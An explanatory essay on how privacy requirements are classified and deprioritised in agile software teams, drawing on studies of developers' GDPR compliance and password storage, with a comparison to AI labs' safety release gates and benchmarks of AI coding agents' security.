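# Privacy requirements, feature delivery and whether AI safety work is deprioritised in the same way

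## What are functional and non-functional requirements, and where do privacy and AI safety belong?

In software engineering, a requirement is a capability or property that a system must have, and engineers usually sort requirements into two groups. A functional requirement specifies what the system must do, such as let a user delete an account. A non-functional requirement, or quality requirement, specifies how well the system must do it or within what limits. Common examples are speed, security and reliability. Privacy requirements specify how a system may collect, use, show, keep or erase personal data. When researchers ask developers, most classify privacy as non-functional, and studies of software teams repeatedly find that teams address it after the features work, if at all.

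Companies that train AI models face a choice that looks similar to the one between privacy and features. Before releasing a more capable model, a company can spend weeks testing it for dangerous abilities and building protections against them, or it can spend less time on this and release sooner. Safety work may lose priority for the same reasons privacy does, or for quite different ones. To tell which, we need to know what kind of requirement each one is, how requirements turn into work, and what counts as deprioritising one.

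### From requirement to finished task

Many software teams use agile development, which means they work in short rounds, build a usable piece of the product in each and revise their plans as they go. *The 2020 Scrum Guide*, by Schwaber and Sutherland, sets out the rules of Scrum, a popular agile framework. Everything the team might do to improve the product goes into one ordered list, the product backlog. An item can be a feature, a defect to fix or some code to tidy up. One person, the product owner, is accountable for the order of the list and for getting the most value out of the team's work. Anyone who wants a different order, including the company's privacy lawyer, has to persuade the product owner. The developers then pick items for each round, which lasts at most a month, in discussion with the product owner.

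Teams use two kinds of conditions to decide when an item is finished. Glinz's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (2025) defines an acceptance criterion as a condition that the implementation of a backlog item must satisfy before stakeholders accept it. The Definition of Done is broader because it is a set of quality conditions that applies to every item. Under Scrum's rules, the team may not release an item that falls short of it, or even present the item at the review near the end of the round, and the item goes back to the backlog. A company can also adopt one Definition of Done as a minimum for all its teams. It then works as a simple release gate, a rule that a product may not ship until it meets a stated condition.

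A privacy demand can therefore sit in two quite different places. As a backlog item, it competes with every feature for rank. As an acceptance criterion or a part of the Definition of Done, it has no rank, because the feature is unfinished without it. (It can still lose, if someone weakens the condition or waves the feature through.)

Companies differ in how they record non-functional requirements. *Non-functional Requirements Documentation in Agile Software Development* (Behutiye, Karhapää and colleagues, 2017) reports on 12 interviews at four companies. Three wrote non-functional requirements into acceptance criteria and Definitions of Done. The fourth mostly passed them on at the whiteboard and relied on what its developers already knew, so the requirements were hard for new developers to see and hard to trace later.

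### The dispute over the label

The line between functional and non-functional requirements is less firm than the definitions above suggest. In *On Non-Functional Requirements*, Glinz (2007) surveyed thirteen textbooks, theses, standards and websites. He found broad agreement on what a functional requirement is, but none on what a non-functional requirement is. Two of the standards did not define the term. One definition limited it to the "nonbehavioral aspects" of a system, while another, from a doctoral thesis, covered "behavioral properties", which Glinz suspected was an unnoticed mistake. Some authors held that non-functional requirements always apply to the whole system, while others allowed them for a single function.

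His objection about wording matters more here. Every definition in his collection classes a requirement to prevent unauthorised access to customer data as non-functional. It is still non-functional when it is stated as a probability of successful intrusion that must stay below 10⁻⁵. But if it is rewritten to require that the database open customer data only to users with an authorised name and password, it describes a function, even though it is still a security requirement.

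Glinz had earlier proposed dropping the terms "functional" and "non-functional", but he gave that up as too radical because practitioners need some way to separate functional concerns from the rest. In 2007 he instead classified each requirement by the concern that led someone to state it: specifying behaviour, restricting timing or volume, securing a particular quality, or imposing some other restriction, such as a legal one. Under this scheme, a non-functional requirement is "an attribute of or a constraint on a system", and rewording a requirement does not change its class.

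*SWEBOK v4*, a guide to the body of knowledge in software engineering, gives a different test. A requirement is functional if one would still have to state it even if the software ran on a computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory, no cost and no failures. All other requirements on the product are non-functional.

Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, examined 346 requirements with labels such as "non-functional" or "quality" from 11 industrial specifications at five companies. They discarded those that they could not understand or that concerned the development process, and split the compound ones, which gave them 530 to classify. Of these, 74.7% described how the system behaves, and the other 25.3% concerned its technical form, such as the platform it runs on. 22.1% of the 530 were ordinary functional requirements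 that had been mislabelled.

The researchers argue that this mislabelling is harmful because companies tend to analyse and test non-functional requirements less thoroughly. By their reasoning, about one requirement in five in their sample would get too little scrutiny because of its label. They take the claim about company practice from other studies and did not observe any testing themselves. Their classification also depends on judgement. In a pilot, raters working independently agreed so poorly that the researchers drew up a decision tree and classified the final set as a pair. They also ran into Glinz's wording problem, with "shall authenticate the user" and "shall contain an authentication component" going into different classes. The quality standard they used has no class for privacy, so the closest match in their data is the 104 security requirements.

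### Sharing a location with friends

Suppose a team is building a messaging app, and the product owner adds this item to the backlog, "A user can share their location with friends." The developers make the phone send its coordinates to a server, which stores them and sends them to the friends' phones. A tester walks around the block, sees the dot move, and the team marks the item as done. Nobody has specified how long the server should keep the coordinates, and storage is cheap, so it keeps them. A year later, the company has a record of where each of these users has slept, worked and seen a doctor, even though the team has met every requirement it was given.

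Suppose instead that the item has a second sentence, "The feature must respect users' privacy." The item now includes a privacy requirement, but no test can show that the feature fails to meet it. One developer may think that encryption is enough, another may add a settings page, and both can report the work as complete. In Glinz's scheme, a qualitative requirement like this cannot be verified directly. People have to judge the running system, build a prototype, or first derive something measurable from the requirement.

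The derived version might read, "The system erases each location within 24 hours, including from copies." A tester can send a location, wait a day and search the database, the backups and the logs. This requirement is functional under the common rule that functional requirements describe behaviour. It also is by the perfect-computer test, since a machine with unlimited memory would still need an instruction to erase the data. By Glinz's rule it stays in the same category as the vague version, because the reason for stating it is still privacy, or the law. The label therefore depends partly on the wording and partly on the classification scheme. A team deciding what is finished needs a requirement it can check, whatever the label, and whether it can check one depends only on the wording.

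Much of the work lies in deleting the data "from copies" as well. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 professional developers a prototype health app and asked them, among other tasks, to process one user's deletion request. Removing or anonymising the data in the live database satisfied the functional side of the task. To comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the developers also had to deal with the backup system, which they had been asked to repair in an earlier task. *Continuously Managing NFRs* (Werner, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a general pattern in which teams break a non-functional requirement into smaller tasks and may meet it only in part, because some of those tasks are still open or nobody has thought of them.

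A checkable criterion covers only what its author thought of. The 24-hour rule, for example, does not stop a company from selling the coordinates within the first hour.

### Safety requirements for AI models

In ordinary engineering, safety means keeping the probability of harm to life, health, property or the environment acceptably low. Under Glinz's glossary, engineers can state safety requirements as either quality or functional requirements. *SWEBOK v4* places safety among the quality constraints and notes that people tend to overlook such requirements. AI models need a narrower definition, so a safety requirement here means that developers must test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or protect people against them, before anyone uses or releases it.

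A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or a harmful tendency, such as deceiving its users. Safeguards are protections against these risks, and include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and restricting who gets access. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have published policies called safety frameworks that link evaluations to safeguards. A typical framework lists the dangerous abilities that the lab tests for, sets a threshold for each, and states which safeguards must be in place once a model crosses it. The lab commits to holding the model back if those safeguards are not ready. Each lab writes its own framework and can change it, and the frameworks differ from one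 lab to another.

These parts of AI safety belong in different categories. How reliably a model refuses dangerous requests is a quality of the product, which varies by degree and affects users in every conversation. A misuse filter is closer to an ordinary function, since it takes in a request and blocks it or lets it pass. An evaluation is neither, because it gives the lab information without changing the model. Glinz and *SWEBOK v4* both separate requirements on the product from requirements on the project or process that creates it. An obligation to evaluate before release is a process requirement, so the functional and non-functional split doesn't apply to it. The rule that links a test result to the decision to ship is a release gate. It resembles a company-wide Definition of Done, but it governs the launch of a whole model, where far more money is at stake and top management usually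 makes the decision.

Wording matters for a gate just as it does for the location feature. "We will release the model only if it is safe" commits a lab to very little. "We will not release the model until an outside team has tried for three weeks to get weapons instructions from it and failed" is a commitment that an outsider could in principle check. Even so, this check is weaker than the one for erased coordinates. A tester can list and search every place where an app stores data, but nobody can try every way of prompting a model, so three weeks without success do not prove that the model lacks the ability.

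The classification also affects how a requirement can be deprioritised. Teams deprioritise a privacy item in a backlog by leaving it near the bottom. A safety evaluation at a release gate is not in a queue, so a lab deprioritises it by shortening the testing period, moving the threshold or granting an exception.

### Three failures behind one word

Suppose an investigator finds year-old coordinates on the messaging company's server, and the press reports that the company deprioritised privacy. That might be true, but at least three different sequences of events could have left the coordinates there.

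In one case, nobody stated that locations should expire. In another, the backlog item included the criterion and the developers tried to meet it, but they did not know that the backup held a location record or how to remove a single record from it. In the last, everyone understood the criterion and somebody had estimated the work at two weeks, but the product owner postponed it until after the launch. Only the last case is deprioritisation in the strict sense, which means that people recognise a requirement but give it less time, money or authority than competing work, and so delay, weaken, override or drop it. The same division applies to AI. A lab may never think to test for some ability, may lack a test that measures it well, or may have the test but release the model before the testers finish.

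The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Writing the requirement down helps when nobody had asked for it, but not when a developer cannot carry it out. Training and better tools help that developer, but they won't change the mind of a product owner who has already decided against the requirement. These cases can overlap. A manager who avoids asking about data retention because acting on the answer would be expensive has left the requirement unstated and, in effect, set it aside. A company that never pays for privacy training is partly responsible for what its developers cannot do.

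Research can partly distinguish between the reasons why software fails to meet privacy requirements. Horstmann and colleagues divided developers into three groups of ten. One group's instructions never mentioned privacy, another's explicitly required privacy compliance, and the third group had the same requirement plus a privacy expert to consult by chat. Instructions and expert help improved the results only slightly, so the absence of a request cannot be the whole explanation. The rest could be due to inability or choice, and there were signs of both. Participants reported severe difficulty with common privacy requirements, and they often worked on functionality and security first.

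Field studies show that these causes can combine in a single piece of work. *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (Werner, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined tasks at three small companies that release software rapidly. With a developer and a manager from each company, the researchers confirmed that 41 tasks were rework caused by a lack of shared understanding of a non-functional requirement. The companies' staff judged 78% of these cases avoidable. A fast pace of change contributed to 33 of the 41 tasks and a lack of domain knowledge to 29, so both contributed to at least 21. One manager's explanation for a neglected usability requirement sounds like a choice: "When it was originally written we just needed it to work." In many of the other tasks, people were in a hurry and also did not know what they were leaving out. The finished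 code alone would not show whether they left a requirement out knowingly, so calling a case deprioritisation requires evidence of what people knew when they decided.

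## Do developers leave privacy out when they build working software?

Developers leave privacy out in most of the studies that have observed them at work. These studies reveal more about the reasons than finished code does, because the researchers choose what to ask for, record how developers respond and question them afterwards. They reveal little about the influence of managers and deadlines, for which workplace interviews and surveys are more useful.

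### A health app with three privacy problems

Horstmann and colleagues built an app for their experiment, and a developer could finish every task in it and still break the law. Patients use the app to book appointments, and doctors can use it to request access to patients' health records. The researchers recruited 30 professionals in Germany, paid them €315 each and gave them up to five hours in a laboratory. The median participant had three years of experience in their current field.

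The first of the three privacy tasks was the deletion request described earlier, which had to cover the backups. Participants all knew the app had backups because they had just worked on the backup function, a task with no privacy requirement.

The second privacy task was a search function that let doctors look up past treatments for a disease. The simplest version shows any doctor the matching records of every patient in the system. A compliant version had to limit doctors to their own patients, use the permissions patients had already given in the app, or leave out identifying information. Finally, participants had to write a function for e-mailing advertisements to all users. Sending these e-mails required the users' consent, which the app had no way of recording.

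The prompted group and the expert-supported group read the request for compliance at both the start and the end of their task description. The control group read no such request. The expert in the chat was a certified data protection officer. Two researchers then checked everyone's code and gave separate scores for function and privacy.

| Group | Working solutions, all four tasks | Fully compliant, three privacy tasks | Partly compliant |
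|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 of 40 | 1 of 30 | 2 |
| Prompted | 28 of 38 | 3 of 29 | 3 |
| Expert-supported | 30 of 40 | 7 of 30 | 1 |

(The prompted group's totals are lower because the researchers left out e-mail functions that did something other than what the task described.)

The paper's headline figure is that 79 of 90 solutions did not comply with the GDPR. The 90 counts three tasks for each of 30 people, so the 79 include tasks that people never finished. Someone who ran out of time on the e-mail function did not put that feature ahead of privacy, because they never finished it.

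Participants produced 58 working solutions to the three privacy tasks: 25 for the deletion, 20 for the search and 13 for the e-mails. Three of the 11 fully compliant results belong to unfinished tasks, so about 8 of the 58 working solutions, or 14%, were compliant. This is a fairer count than the headline figure, which implies 12%, but the proportion barely changes. Only about 50 of the 79 failures were working features that violated the GDPR. In the other 29 or so, the participant had not delivered the feature as described either.

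The three unfinished but compliant results reverse the usual pattern. Two expert-supported participants had started a consent check before their code could send the e-mails, and one prompted participant had restricted the search to consenting patients but had not finished the search.

Among working solutions, at most 1 of 18 complied in the control group, 2 of 19 in the prompted group and 5 of 21 in the expert-supported group. The differences are in the expected direction, but with ten people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers call their study qualitative and do not claim that it generalises.

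### What the developers knew

In interviews after the tasks, ten participants said that the user's data also had to be deleted from the backups, but only two of them had done this. The other tasks showed a similar gap. Twenty-eight of the 30 participants said that not every doctor should have access to patient data, and 22 said the way to make the advertising compliant was to get consent, but none of the 13 working e-mail functions checked for consent.

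The interviews show that people could recognise the privacy problem when asked, but not that most participants had it in mind while coding and knowingly set it aside. The interviewers had raised the subject of privacy and gone through the tasks one by one, so some participants may have thought of the backups for the first time during the interview.

The evidence that participants chose to leave privacy out is better for a few of them. One used ready-made functions that returned all users despite suspecting this was a bad idea, and said they had been "too lazy" to do otherwise. Another noticed that the app had no newsletter subscription but wrote the mailing function anyway because the task asked for it. Four said they ran short of time and put functionality first. One of them had planned to look into data protection once everything worked.

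Other participants could not do what the law required, or did not know what it was. Fourteen said they lacked technical experience, for example with the app's programming framework, and six said they lacked experience with data protection. One control participant looked up part of the GDPR during the task and found it full of "legalese". When the interviewers asked about privacy, 22 participants talked about security, and 16 mentioned encryption, which protects a backup from thieves but does not remove the data of a patient who has asked for deletion.

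Ten participants pointed out flaws in the existing code but did not consider it their job to fix them. This does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure, because these developers saw a requirement but thought it was someone else's responsibility. In a company, this could leave a problem unfixed even though everyone knows about it.

Only 4 of the 30 participants searched the web for anything about privacy, although 19 later said they were only slightly confident, or not confident at all, that their solutions complied. Four of the ten who could ask the expert did so. Of the other six, one was afraid of asking too much and another just wanted to get the tasks done.

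Five of that group's seven compliant results came from three of the people who contacted the expert, but the expert's help doesn't fully explain those results. One of the three had already dealt with the backups before mentioning them in the chat, and another thought the expert's answer about backups was "kind of obvious". People who ask about privacy may be those who would have taken care of it anyway.

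### Thirty-six designs on paper

In *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, Senarath and Arachchilage (2018) asked 36 developers to design a service through which patients pay doctors for remote consultations. They told all the participants to treat privacy as a requirement, so the shortcomings they found cannot be due to developers not being asked to consider it. Participants worked out how the service would affect the privacy of the people involved, listed the data it should collect, and drew diagrams of the data flows and the database, but did not have to write code. They then answered questions about how they had done the tasks.

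Thirty of the 36 developers (83.3%) regarded privacy as a non-functional requirement. Senarath and Arachchilage argue that this is why participants gave other requirements priority. Their counts offer only limited support for that, because just ten participants complained that privacy contradicted the system's requirements, so at least 20 of the 30 who called privacy non-functional did not report such a conflict.

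More participants had trouble with the work itself. Fourteen could not tell whether they had applied privacy practices properly, and twelve struggled to turn privacy principles into techniques they could build. Seven said they did not know the established practices. Six held opinions that worked against privacy, such as the belief that storing raw data in a secure database does users no harm. The counts add up to 49, so some people had more than one of these problems.

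The first three of these difficulties are forms of inability. The ten complaints about contradictions are closer to deprioritisation, and at least one of those participants had deliberately left out anonymisation because the client might need to identify patients by ethnic background. The six participants with contrary opinions are harder to classify because they had received a general request for privacy but did not accept that it covered the technique in question. A more specific requirement might have resolved the disagreement.

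The designs support what participants said about their abilities. Twenty-two of the 36 included encryption and 20 included anonymisation, but only 18 set a period after which the service would delete data. Ten participants said they had carried out a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a system could harm the people whose data it holds. The researchers judged that two of them had succeeded, both of whom had training in the method.

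The sample and the task limit what we can conclude from these figures. Senarath and Arachchilage invited 6,000 active GitHub users and received 118 replies. Thirty-seven people took part, and the researchers discarded one entry for poor quality, so the results describe 36 people, or 0.6% of those invited. People willing to do the exercise for a $15 voucher may care more about privacy than most developers, or differ from them in other ways.

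The researchers also wrote a conflict into the scenario by suggesting that the service could earn money from user data, through advertising and by sharing it with insurers and hospitals, and then telling participants in the next sentence to consider privacy. Real clients make such demands, but the share of participants who saw a contradiction, 10 of 36, partly reflects this wording.

One participant described the pressure of ordinary work: "A developer just needs to get stuff out the door so they can eat." The researchers deliberately left workplace concerns out of their analysis, so the five problems they list probably understate how often developers set privacy aside at work.

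### Asking for secure passwords

The cleanest comparison between asking developers to meet a requirement and not asking them comes from a series of experiments on password storage. Storing passwords securely is a security requirement, but as with a privacy requirement, developers can ignore it and still build software that works.

A careful developer uses a hash function to turn each password into a string that is very hard to turn back, and stores only that string. Before hashing, the software adds a random value called a salt, so that two users with the same password get different strings. Someone who steals the database then has to guess each password separately. If the developer stores passwords in plain text instead, users can register just as easily and won't notice the difference.

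Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students in Bonn a day to write the registration code for a university social network. The researchers told half the students to store passwords securely. The other half believed the study was about the usability of programming tools. None of the ten unprompted students protected the passwords. Seven of the ten prompted students did so to some degree, and four reached the level the researchers regarded as industry best practice.

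A pilot round accidentally showed that some of the unprompted students had the necessary skills. After finishing their code, participants filled in a questionnaire that included questions about secure password storage, and some then went back and added the protection. These students had left it out mainly because nobody had asked for it.

A larger study a year later, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018), kept 18 of the original 20 students and added 22 more, so the two studies are not independent. Of the 20 unprompted students, 2 attempted secure storage and neither achieved it. Of the 20 prompted students, 14 attempted it and 12 succeeded. The difference in attempts was statistically significant (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple tests).

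The unprompted students' explanations cover all three kinds of failure. Eight did not know that hashing and salting mattered, and two believed their passwords were secure although they had done nothing to protect them. Two others tried to protect the passwords but failed. The remaining eight knew about the requirement or the need for security but left it out. Of these, three said functionality mattered more to them, two said security was not part of the task, and three gave no reason. Naiakshina and colleagues warn that embarrassment could have distorted these self-reported explanations in either direction.

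Six prompted students did not attempt secure storage even though the task required it. All of them blamed technical difficulties, and three had not got the registration to work at all. They left security out partly because they lacked the skill and partly because they wanted a working function first.

Many students said they would have taken more care for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired freelancers online to write the registration code for a sports photo site, for €100 or €200, and 43 submitted usable work. The researchers left one freelancer, who suspected that the job was a study, out of their statistical tests. Of the remaining 42, 13 of the 21 prompted freelancers protected the passwords in their first submission, compared with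 4 of the 21 unprompted ones.

When a freelancer delivered plain-text passwords, the researchers, posing as the client, replied that the password was readable and asked whether the freelancer could also store it securely. The student experiments had not included this step. Eighteen people received the request, 15 of them from the unprompted group, and twelve then added hashing. Half of the 18 needed at most a little over three hours, and one called the job "a piece of cake" and finished it in ten minutes.

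The other six responded to the request with insecure methods. Three used Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse without a key, though one of them thought it was "very tough to decrypt". The other three used encryption with a key, so someone who stole both the key and the stored passwords could read them all. Of the 12 who added hashing, only 4 scored at least 6 on the researchers' 7-point scale, the score that counted as best practice in the first student study. Several used an outdated hash function without salt.

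Some developers also appear to see security as additional work to charge for. One freelancer said that he could not find password protection in the requirements and asked for an extra €20 to add it. When the job offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. The level of pay had no statistically significant effect on whether the code was secure, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

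Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report two further checks in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, a review of their own work. They repeated the freelancer experiment but told participants it was a study, and found that the original deception had made no significant difference. They also gave the task to company developers, who stored passwords more securely than students and freelancers did but still behaved differently depending on whether the task asked for security.

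Developers who write their own specification do not necessarily add a requirement that the task left out. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 people with programming experience to write code for storing a password, and told about half of them to write a specification first. The task did not mention security. Of the 61 who had to write a specification, 27 earned at least one point for security, compared with 10 of the 34 who wrote none. The effect was small, and only 2 of the 138 reached best practice. People can only specify what they think of, so writing a specification helps those who already know that passwords need protection but have not yet considered it.

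### Why asking achieved less for privacy

Among the students, the request for secure passwords raised the number of secure solutions from 0 to 12 out of 20. In the health app, the request for compliance raised the number of fully compliant solutions only from 1 of 30 to 3 of 29, and the number of at least partly compliant solutions from 3 to 6.

A large part of the difference is that developers don't know how to meet privacy requirements. A developer who reads "store the passwords securely" can look up a standard answer and copy it, as all 12 successful students in the 2018 experiment did. Developers have no equivalent snippet for making an unfamiliar app comply with the GDPR. They first have to work out that deletion extends to backups or that advertising needs separate consent, and then build something that fits the system.

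The differences between the health app's tasks support this explanation, because full compliance was more common where the difficult part was already built. Six of the 11 fully compliant results came from the doctors' search, and five of those six used the app's existing permission system. The deletion and e-mail tasks produced the other five between them. For the deletion, participants had to edit existing backups, and for the e-mails they had to create a consent system from scratch.

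But Horstmann and colleagues also found signs that the same people gave privacy low priority. Six of the ten people in that group never asked the expert, who could have told them what the law required. Reusing a permission system is easier and takes less work, so the search results fit a reluctance to spend effort almost as well as a lack of skill. The experiment cannot separate low priority from lack of skill, because someone who finds a requirement difficult has more reason to postpone it.

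The students' instruction was also more specific than the health app's. It named the thing to protect, whereas the health app's instruction was to comply in general, much like the sentence about respecting users' privacy in the location-sharing example. An instruction to erase the user from all backups might have worked far better, but no group in the study received one, so a vague requirement could explain part of what looks like inability.

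Differences in scoring also exaggerate the contrast. The 2018 and 2019 experiments counted a password as secure if the developer had used any kind of hashing, however outdated, while the health app's measure of full compliance gave no credit for partial compliance. If the freelancers' first submissions must score at least 6 of 7 points to pass, the prompted group's lead shrinks, with 5 of 21 passing compared with 2 of 21 in the unprompted group. By this stricter standard, asking for secure passwords also had a modest effect. Many more people tried to store passwords securely when asked, but how well they did depended on what they knew.

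### When a model writes the code

Developers now leave much of the programming to AI coding agents, models that write, run and revise code with little supervision. In vibe coding, a person describes what the software should do and largely accepts what the agent produces. The description is usually a list of functions, so the agent is in much the same position as the unprompted students.

The results are similar too. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six frontier models on tasks that state what the software should do but leave the agent to recognise the security risk. The models' code usually works but is rarely secure. On larger tasks, a smaller share of solutions work, but the share that are secure does not change. Giving the agent more turns does not improve security. The benchmark dates from October 2026, so the problem is not confined to older, weaker models.

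The models almost never prevent weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, and many privacy requirements are unstated policies. For example, the code of a medical search function does not show which doctors should see which patients unless someone has written the rule down or built it into a permission system. Agents would therefore probably do badly on the health app's tasks, although the benchmark tests security, not compliance with privacy law.

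Earlier benchmarks suggest that skill at programming does not guarantee secure code. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) recreates situations in which programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Two agents solved 39% and 41.9% of its tasks correctly, and about 9% of their solutions were both correct and secure. Two others solved 41.9% and 42.9% correctly, with about 14% both correct and secure. Across all the agents, those that wrote more correct code generally also wrote more secure code, but the relationship was loose.

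Not being asked for security doesn't fully explain why agents write insecure code either. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that more than 70% of the functionally correct code agents wrote for its tasks contained exploitable vulnerabilities, and that existing ways of prompting agents to write safer code were inadequate. This is closer to the health app result than the password result, because a reminder left most of the problem in place.

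Training can make coding agents more secure. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares agents' working steps and finds that insecure agents are less likely to plan, code and test for security requirements that the task does not state. The researchers then trained a model on examples that made this planning and testing explicit. The trained model wrote code that was both working and secure on more tasks, and it also improved on general coding tests, so at least in this case, better security did not reduce functionality.

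It is hard to tell whether an agent was unable to meet a requirement or set it aside, because a benchmark score does not show whether the model failed to detect a risk or detected it and carried on. The shortage of planning and testing in *SecureVibe* is consistent with either. We can be more confident about remedies. Stating the requirement helps too little on its own, while changing how the model works has produced clear gains.

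There is much less evidence about privacy than about security. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) tests whether automated tools can detect GDPR violations in Android apps, which is a different skill from writing an app without them. *From Legal Text to Tech Specs* (2025) comes closer. It used language models to modify software to meet the consent rules in California's privacy law, but it had no established measure of whether the modified software complied. Without such a measure, researchers can't score privacy as they have scored security.

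Only one participant in the health app study, a member of the prompted group, consulted a language model during the tasks. The participant asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot how to delete data in compliance with privacy rules, and the answer covered the right to be forgotten, data retention and practical steps for removal. The participant then anonymised the user's details in one table of the backups but left the patient's ID in others.

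## Why does privacy lose inside companies?

The participants in the health app experiment had no manager, no launch date and no colleagues who could take over a problem. Most developers at work have all three, and when researchers ask them about privacy, five causes of neglect come up repeatedly. First, nobody turns the general demand for privacy into a task. Second, it is hard to tell whether the finished software meets that demand. Third, many people think privacy is someone else's job. Fourth, protecting privacy delays the team, although most of the harm from neglecting it falls on users. Fifth, managers with a deadline reward the work they can see.

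In *The Perspective of Agile Software Developers on Data Privacy*, Peixoto, Gorschek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 109 practitioners and identified 16 factors that affect their decisions: six personal, five behavioural and five environmental. The factors include confusion between privacy and security, reliance on informal practices, and gaps in organisational support.

The evidence on why privacy loses comes almost entirely from interviews and surveys, and the samples are small. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), which reports interviews with 30 practitioners, lists ten earlier interview studies, none with more than 27 interviewees. People who agree to talk about privacy probably care more about it than their colleagues do. None of the studies in this section recorded how many hours a team spent on privacy or what a delay cost. The studies can show that people feel a certain pressure,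 but not how much of the neglect that pressure explains.

### Requirements that arrive as wishes

Typically, a privacy expert who knows the law writes the requirements, and a team coordinator, such as a product owner or project manager, forwards them to the developers. Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024) found this when they interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten coordinators for *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*. In the most common arrangement, the company hires an outside expert only to write the requirements, so the developers have nobody to ask when something is unclear.

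Privacy requirements can be too vague to implement. The researchers showed participants sample requirements, including one for access control on a database. Six coordinators could not tell from this one what the team should build, and seven developers said that someone would first have to define the access rules. One coordinator wanted to know which users would get access, in what role, and whether to the whole table or only parts of it. Another, whose team had to let customers download invoices containing employees' data, said that a requirement is "very often just a wish". The instruction to respect users' privacy in the location-sharing example is vague in the same way.

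The law doesn't supply the missing detail. Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2021), in *I'm all Ears!*, asked 20 developers how they would apply each of the GDPR's six principles to an online health service. Almost all could name a technique, such as encryption, for keeping data confidential and safe from tampering. But nine did not know how to implement storage limitation, the rule against keeping data longer than necessary, and eight did not know how to implement purpose limitation, which forbids using data for a new purpose that is incompatible with the original one. Only three developers came from Europe and 17 did not know the GDPR, so the counts may overstate the difficulty for developers who regularly work under it. Still, the pattern matches the password experiments, in which developers coped best when they could look up a standard technique.

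A privacy impact assessment could show what these general rules require of a particular product, but few teams seem to carry one out. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (Prybylo, Haghighi et al., 2024) surveyed 362 people in 23 countries, including developers, testers, product managers and security specialists. Of the 311 who answered the question about assessments, 43 (14%) said their team had produced one, 57% said it had not, and about a quarter did not know. Some companies may have carried out assessments without telling these respondents, but developers who have never heard of an assessment cannot turn its findings into tasks. About half of the teams that produced one did so during planning and analysis, and most of the others did so later, when the design is harder to change.

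### Finding out whether it worked

Users complain when a feature fails, but nobody outside the company can see when software keeps data it should have erased, because the software still works. Someone inside has to look for the problem, and in many companies nobody does.

Eight of the ten privacy experts interviewed by Horstmann and colleagues said they relied on other employees to tell them whether the software met their requirements. Five of them said they lacked the technical skills to check for themselves. Five experts said there was no verification process at all, and one said of handing over the requirements, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it". Four mentioned regular audits that might catch a problem later. A developer who had worked for large and small clients had never seen a proper formal privacy assessment after a system was finished.

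Staff did test the requirements that were easy to test. Three coordinators said they had created dummy accounts with different levels of access and checked what each account could open. Deletion is harder to check because, as one coordinator pointed out, a form deleted from the live system can return when the company restores a backup. Most participants in the health app experiment failed to account for this.

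Developers also use a lot of code they did not write. In *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers*, Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid (2022) summarise four years of their own research and explain that advertising and crash-reporting libraries can collect personal data without the developer's knowledge. They cite a finding that 19% of the most popular Android apps for children collected sensitive data unlawfully between 2016 and 2018. Some advertising tools let developers limit the collection, but the setting may be several menus deep, where only developers already looking for it will find it.

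Auditing third-party software would help, but it is unclear how many companies do it. In the survey by Prybylo and colleagues, about 56% of the security and privacy specialists said that their company audits the security of third-party software, and about 38% did not know. Even a security audit may miss privacy problems, because a library can send users' locations to an advertiser over a secure connection.

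### Someone else's job

Ten of the 20 developers whom Alhazmi and Arachchilage interviewed said that a separate team should handle privacy. One of them explained, "My main role is to implement customer requirements." Hadar, Hasson and colleagues found a similar attitude in *Privacy by designers* (2017), for which they interviewed 27 developers who design software systems and had an average of 12 years' experience. Seventeen said that privacy was not their responsibility, six accepted that it was, and four gave no clear answer. Those interviews took place in 2013 and 2014, before the GDPR, but Alhazmi and Arachchilage's later study suggests that the attitude persisted, at least outside Europe.

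A company may not have a separate privacy team, or the team may disagree with developers about who is responsible for privacy. Five of the ten privacy experts interviewed by Horstmann and colleagues held developers responsible for implementing the requirements properly, and another saw the expert's role as purely advisory. So developers and experts can each leave privacy to the other and believe they have done their jobs. Most of them communicated through a coordinator, so they rarely had a chance to discover the misunderstanding.

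Coordinators often send privacy questions to the security staff. Seven of the ten said that employees in security roles were also responsible for privacy. Hadar and colleagues found that most of the developers in their study defined privacy in terms of security, and only one mentioned limiting the data that a company collects. If everyone treats privacy as protection from hackers, nobody is responsible for asking whether the company should hold the data at all.

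Appointing a privacy officer makes someone responsible for privacy, but many employees work at companies without one or don't know whether theirs has one. Of the 268 managers and developers Prybylo and colleagues asked, about 43% said their company had a privacy officer or someone similar, 38% said it did not, and 18% were unsure. When teams carried out privacy impact assessments, the people involved ranged from developers and testers to lawyers, chief executives and clients.

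Developers may still act on privacy problems when they come across them. When the same survey asked what they would do about a privacy concern, more than 95% gave answers that the researchers considered serious. About 36% would fix it within the company and tell the client and upper management, 35% would pass it to a supervisor, and 20% would turn to security specialists or lawyers. These answers may overstate what developers would do in practice, because the participants knew that the survey was about privacy and saying they would act took no effort. But the answers are compatible with the interviews, because a developer can be willing to fix a problem without being responsible for looking for it.

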